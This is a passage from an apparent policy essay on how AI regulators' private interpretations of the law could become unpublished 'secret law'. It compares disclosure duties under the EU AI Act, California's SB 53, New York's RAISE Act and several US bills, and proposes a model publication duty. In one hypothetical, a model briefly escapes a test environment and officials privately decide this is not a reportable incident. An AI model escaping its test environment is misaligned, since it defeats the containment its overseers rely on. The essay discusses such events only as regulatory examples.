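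Wyden also wrote in April that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that this concerns a different classified opinion from the March ruling. Section 402 should apply if the FISA court wrote the opinion after June 2015, but officials have no equivalent duty to publish it if it came from the executive branch's own lawyers.

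### The Office of Legal Counsel

OLC's presumption in favour of publishing significant opinions resembles section 402, but OLC has no deadline and need not summarise an opinion it withholds. An index of OLC opinions became public in 2023, which makes it easier to request particular ones. The index partly addresses CREW's complaint that outsiders could not know what to ask for, though an opinion's title may reveal little about how OLC interpreted a law.

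Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to create a legal duty to disclose such interpretations, but none has become law. After his 2008 hearing, Feingold introduced a bill to make the Attorney General tell Congress when the Justice Department concluded that a statute did not bind the executive branch. Later bills, including the one Rudesill supported, would have required OLC to publish its opinions.

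Section 402 would fit OLC poorly if Congress copied it word for word, because the FISA court's rulings take effect, while OLC sometimes advises against a plan that officials then abandon. Congress could instead require publication once an agency acts on OLC's advice or treats it as forbidding something the agency would otherwise have to do. Officials could still ask OLC in private whether an idea was legal, and the public would learn about the interpretations that affect what the government does.

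### A model duty for an AI regulator

A publication duty for AI could correct several faults in section 402. Suppose Congress created an AI review office and gave it these instructions:

1. The office must number every ruling and list it in a public index within 30 days, even if it withholds the text.
2. Within the same 30 days, it must publish any interpretation that it used in the ruling and would apply to another developer or model. This includes interpretations that exempt a model.
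3. It may withhold test scores, test questions, trade secrets and the developer's name. It may withhold a numerical threshold only if it describes the threshold in words.
4. If it cannot publish an interpretation safely, it must publish a summary, send the full text to Congress, and get an outside panel's consent to any delay beyond 30 days. The panel may allow up to a year.
5. If it misses a deadline, it may not use the interpretation in another case until it publishes.

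The time limit runs from the ruling, so officials can't gain time by delaying the review. The second instruction avoids the vague word "significant". Consecutive numbers would let outsiders notice a missing entry. The last instruction goes further than FOIA, which restricts the use of unpublished precedents only against private parties. It would also stop the office from reusing a secret exemption, although the first developer could keep its permission.

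Officials could still evade the duty by claiming that a ruling was unique and then quietly following it in later cases. Congress could ask an inspector general to compare a sample of new rulings with old ones, much as Tax Analysts wanted to do with tax letters before the letters became public.

Suppose the law requires a review of any model "capable of carrying out a serious cyberattack", which the office secretly defines as a score of 60 or more. A laboratory's model scores 48 by itself, but the laboratory plans to sell a program that lets forty copies of the model share what they learn, and together they score 73. The laboratory argues that the law covers models, not the programs that run them. The office disagrees and orders a review.

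The office could publish this entry: "Ruling 14. The office tests a model together with any software that its developer supplies for running it." A start-up could then test its own product the same way, and a critic could argue that the office had interpreted the word "model" too broadly. Neither would need to know the laboratory's name, the scores of 48 and 73, or how the copies share information.

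The office could describe the threshold of 60 in general terms, such as the skill of an experienced professional breaking into a well-defended company network. A developer near the threshold would still have to ask for the number in confidence.

### When the interpretation reveals the secret

Ruling 14 is easy to publish because its wording covers many kinds of software. Suppose the office had instead decided only that copies of a model count as one model if they share memory while they work. If one laboratory had discovered that method but not yet announced it, publishing the ruling would give its rivals the idea.

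The office could hide the method by publishing broader wording, such as "any software". But if it had decided only the narrower question, other developers might delay products that the ruling didn't cover. The 2024 surveillance definition has the same fault, and its broad wording is the law itself. It would be better to publish an accurate summary without the method, mark it as a summary, and release the exact wording when the product goes on sale. By then customers might see that the copies share memory.

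A description of the threshold can also reveal too much, for example by mentioning water utilities. The office could refer instead to "attacks on critical infrastructure" until engineers fixed the weakness. Developers would have less guidance in the meantime, and the office would need to explain the exact standard to them privately.

A duty to publish is harder to apply to interpretations that reveal gaps in the law. Suppose the office concludes that the law doesn't cover a model that becomes dangerous only after a customer trains it further. Any published version of this interpretation would reveal the gap, and a careless developer could then sell models that stop just short of the threshold and leave customers to do the rest of the training. If the office tells only the laboratory that asked, that laboratory gets a private exemption, and Congress may hear no public demand to fix the law.

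A short delay in publishing is justified here if the office tells Congress immediately and Congress might act. The delay should end when Congress closes the gap or the panel's year runs out, whichever comes first. Publishing after a year could still help a developer exploit a gap that Congress had ignored, but the people exposed to its models would at least know which part of the law to ask Congress to change.

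## What current AI laws and bills would publish

Legislators have written publication duties mainly for AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that rules for the strongest models should make companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. The public can learn from a framework how a company plans to manage its risks, but not what officials privately told the company the law required. Current laws and bills do much less to make those private answers public.

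### The European Union

Article 78 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to protect confidential information they obtain in their work. The interests it protects include trade secrets, source code, national security and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. When officials write an interpretation of the Act themselves, they have not obtained it from a developer, so Article 78 gives them little reason to hide it unless publishing it would reveal a company's secret or undermine an investigation.

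Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act, including what counts as an "AI system" and which practices the Act prohibits. The Commission published guidelines on both subjects in February 2025 and on general-purpose models that July. The July guidelines treat a developer's further training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, not as the creation of a new model. American officials in the imagined release ruling gave one laboratory a very similar answer in confidence, whereas the Commission published its answer, so competitors could use it and critics could object. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

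Developers can show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice, also published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter send their safety frameworks and reports on their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They publish only summaries, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

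The AI Office has to decide whether these reports are good enough, and it may do much of this in conversation with developers. The Commission wrote in its July guidelines that it expected close informal cooperation with developers while they train their most capable models. If the AI Office emails one developer that testing a model in English alone is enough, the Act doesn't require it to tell the others. An outsider who suspected that the email existed could request it under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission could withhold it to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

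The Act's treatment of exemptions leaves a similar gap. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 52, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model doesn't appear on the list. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish the argument, although developers of similar models would want to read it.

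The Commission can also settle a case by making a developer's promises binding. Article 93 allows this after a "structured dialogue" about a systemic risk, but doesn't itself require publication. EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for binding decisions, and the developer can challenge them in the EU's courts. To challenge one, a competitor would usually have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which is hard to do if it hasn't seen the settlement.

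### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify what they removed. They don't need permission to release a model, so officials make far fewer decisions that could become secret law.

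Developers also file some reports in confidence with California's Office of Emergency Services. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and large developers regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 exempts both kinds of report, and certain whistleblower reports, from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual account of the incidents that combines the details and removes the names.

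These exemptions cover what companies and their employees submit, but not officials' replies. If the office wrote to a developer that a model's brief escape from a test environment was not a "critical safety incident", the letter would not automatically be exempt. But the annual report wouldn't reveal the decision, because the developer would have had no incident to report.

California has an unusual protection against rules hidden in guidance. A general statute bars state agencies from enforcing a guideline, manual or instruction that is really a regulation unless they have adopted it through the public rulemaking procedure. Lawyers call such rules "underground regulations", and anyone can ask the state's Office of Administrative Law to decide whether a rule is one. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court refused to give effect to a labour agency's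 written enforcement policy because the agency had not adopted it through that procedure.

But the court also said that advice to one party in a specific case is not a regulation, and that an agency may collect its earlier advice letters in a manual that only summarises them. An emergency official could therefore answer developers one at a time without making an underground regulation. If she turned those answers into a general instruction for her staff, she would probably need to propose it publicly first.

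SB 53 makes one kind of exemption public. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, but it must designate the federal rule by regulation, so every developer can see which rule qualifies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that made it follow California's model. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state protects sensitive reports from disclosure and publishes its own annual reports. Like California, New York does not approve individual models before release.

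New York is creating a specialised office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. It will probably develop more consistent views than an emergency agency would about what counts as an incident or an adequate framework. That consistency is useful to developers, but it also makes the office's private answers more likely to serve as precedent.

### Rules and orders in the FRONTIER Act

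Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to Targeted News Service, she released a summary of the new version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The provisions described here are from the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and may have changed.

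The July bill would make the main rules public. Its threshold, 10^26 computing operations, is written into the statute. An Under Secretary of Commerce could raise it only through a regulation that takes effect at least 180 days after publication, and would have to review it every two years and publish the decision and reasons online. By contrast, the threshold under Trump's June order (Executive Order 14409) is classified.

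She would also have to publish criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", which triggers a new public report. A laboratory with an improved model could then consult those criteria before asking officials for a private ruling.

Officials would still have to apply these criteria to particular models, and they could write other guidance without consulting the public. The July bill requires every regulation to go through the usual notice-and-comment process, which doesn't cover interpretive rules or general statements of policy. FOIA would still require the department to publish interpretations that apply generally, but as with the energy memoranda, officials might not recognise that their answers to individual companies had come to apply generally.

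The bill includes some private exemptions. Large developers would report to the Under Secretary on the risks of using their own models internally, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that she agrees to. If she let one developer report once a year, the clause wouldn't require her to tell the others. Developers could also delay the public report on a model they supply under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. They would have to send the report to the Under Secretary, but the public might never see it if the model stayed in classified use.

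The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess at least every six months whether the developers' precautions were adequate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises related duties for developers to publish reports on new models, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Developers would also publish redacted copies of the verification organisations' reports, but the unredacted copies sent to the Under Secretary would be exempt from FOIA. The exemption's wording covers reports and supporting materials that she receives, but it doesn't clearly cover a letter in which she tells a developer what the law means.

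The central standard is vague enough to need a lot of interpretation. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of both. A verification organisation would have to submit its tests and methods for the Under Secretary's approval before it could get a licence. The approved tests and methods could therefore determine much of what "adequate" means in practice, and the licensing provisions do not require her to publish them.

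An unusual clause in the bill would give legal force even to informal advice. The bill would protect verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct. As a matter of law, an organisation has not committed wilful misconduct if it met its obligations and followed all applicable "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations by the Under Secretary".

Suppose the Under Secretary emails a verification organisation, recommending that it count possible future medical discoveries among a model's benefits. The organisation does so and concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks. The model later helps someone carry out an attack, and a victim's family sues the organisation. The email could help defeat the lawsuit, even though the family didn't know it existed. They couldn't demand documents until a judge had ruled on the organisation's request to dismiss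 the case. The judge might decide that a private email isn't an "applicable" recommendation. Congress could avoid the question by limiting the protection to published advice.

### Emergency orders with written reasons

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This broadly means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

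A final order under the bill would need a written statement of the facts and the Secretary's main reasons. It would also have to describe the dangerous conduct, state the conditions for lifting the order and suggest a remedy if one existed. In his June letter to Anthropic, Lutnick gave no reasons. Anthropic would have found an order under the bill much easier to dispute or comply with. The bill also provides ways to set aside, limit or suspend an order, so the Secretary's decision would not necessarily stand.

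But an order would take effect when officials served it on the developer, even before publication. A provisional order would need to state only its "preliminary basis". An order would also bind outsiders who knowingly helped the developer break it, but only if they had actual notice of it. This condition resembles FOIA's rule on unpublished requirements.

The bill could also discourage the Secretary from publishing his test methods. He must apply any published methods that bear on the danger in a technical assessment before he makes his finding, but he can skip this step if he has published none. Congress could fix this by requiring a technical assessment in every case and letting him explain afterwards if an emergency left no time for one.

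### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Formalising it could make the system considerably more open, because a formal licence comes with legal duties that a voluntary review doesn't.

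Unless Congress provided otherwise in the MONITOR Act, general federal law would apply when an agency refused a company's written application. The agency would usually have to give a brief statement of its reasons, and the company could ordinarily ask a court to review the refusal. FOIA's duty to post final orders would also apply, subject to its exemptions.

The duty to give reasons applies to refusals, so officials could approve a model in one line and leave their interpretation of the law unpublished. A developer that got the approval it wanted would not appeal. If officials had decided that a limited preview doesn't count as a "release", other developers and the public could not learn this from the approval. Schiff could fix this by requiring short public reasons for approvals too, at least when officials interpret an unclear term.

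Congress could also make things worse by copying the export statute, which excludes most ordinary judicial review. A licensing system modeled on that statute would give Commerce formal power to stop releases without giving developers a practical way to argue that the department had misread the law.

### Limits on how fast models improve

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise clear rules, transparency from developers, and government oversight with due process. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text, so they can still add duties for officials.

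The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require a company to specify and obey limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow.

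A growth limit would be harder to publish than most AI rules. Suppose CAISI tells one laboratory that its models' scores on a research test may not rise by more than 10 per cent a month. This is a rule under Goitein's definition, even if it applies to nobody else. But competitors might infer from the figure how fast the laboratory was improving. CAISI could publish the kind of test and its reasons for setting a limit but withhold the figure. If it gave a second laboratory a limit of 20 per cent, Congress would need both figures to judge whether the difference was fair.

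Evaluators who work inside companies would also answer many questions aloud, such as an engineer might ask about whether a small internal experiment counts as "deployment." FOIA wouldn't cover an answer that nobody had written down, but evaluators at other companies could still hear it at staff meetings and begin to apply it. The sponsors could require evaluators to log any interpretation they expect a company to follow, then have CAISI publish those that apply more widely.

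Due process would help the company that receives a decision, but not necessarily a competitor or a hospital that takes no part in it.

Hashim and colleagues write that the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary would therefore probably first interpret the law in orders about particular models, before officials had written general standards. Those early decisions would be especially important because staff would have little else to consult when drafting the standards.

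All three federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier federal draft included a three-year ban on certain state laws about developing AI models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. If states keep their powers, they can require developers to publish more and their own officials to explain their decisions, but they can't require the Commerce Department to publish its interpretations.

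### When buying a model is "collection"

In public guidance from 2024, US intelligence agencies concluded that acquiring a model trained on Americans' data does not generally count as collecting that data. This matters because officials must follow special procedures when they collect information about Americans.

The interpretation is plausible, since a model does not store its training data as a searchable file. But models sometimes memorise parts of it. If an analyst got a model to reproduce a Chicago teacher's private messages, the teacher might reasonably think the agency had now collected them. The word "generally" allows for such exceptions.

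Readers can have this argument because they know how the agencies interpret "collecting", whereas before 2013 they did not know how "relevant" was interpreted for phone records. An important interpretation can also be short and public without revealing which models an agency owns or what it asks them. However, the guidance is easier to change than a statute, and if the agencies replaced it, section 402 would not require publication of the new version, because its publication duty covers court rulings.

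### Where interpretations could accumulate

The table compares what officials would have to disclose. "General law" marks what existing federal law would require under the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals unless Congress provided otherwise.

| Law or bill | Rule | Ruling | Exemption | Guidance | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public | Reasons go to the developer | Model left off a public list, without published reasons | General guidelines public; informal advice can stay private | EU courts |
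| SB 53 | Public | No release approvals | Federal substitutes designated by public regulation | General rules need public adoption; individual advice can stay private | State courts |
| RAISE Act | Public | No release approvals | Mainly size limits in the statute | Individual advice can stay private | State courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Public regulations | Final emergency orders need reasons; served on the developer | Some reports delayed or rescheduled privately | Individual advice can stay private | Orders can be set aside, limited or suspended |
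| MONITOR Act | General law: public regulations | Approval before release; general law requires reasons for refusals | General law: reasons not usually needed if granted | General law: publish if generally applicable | General law: courts |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government safety standards | Power to block releases and limit growth | General law: reasons not usually needed if granted | General law: publish if generally applicable | Due process promised; general law: courts |

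Unpublished law is most likely to come from decisions that favour developers, because officials seldom have to explain them and the developers won't ask for an explanation. This would matter most under the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, since officials would decide many more cases than they do in California or New York.

Advice to individual developers can become a rule over time. One email about an English-language test may never matter again. But if the AI Office or an American regulator gives the same answer to six developers, it has adopted a rule, even if it never gives that answer again. None of the laws and bills in the table clearly specifies when repeated private advice must become public. California comes closest, because its officials can't turn the advice into a general instruction without a public process, but they could legally keep sending separate letters.
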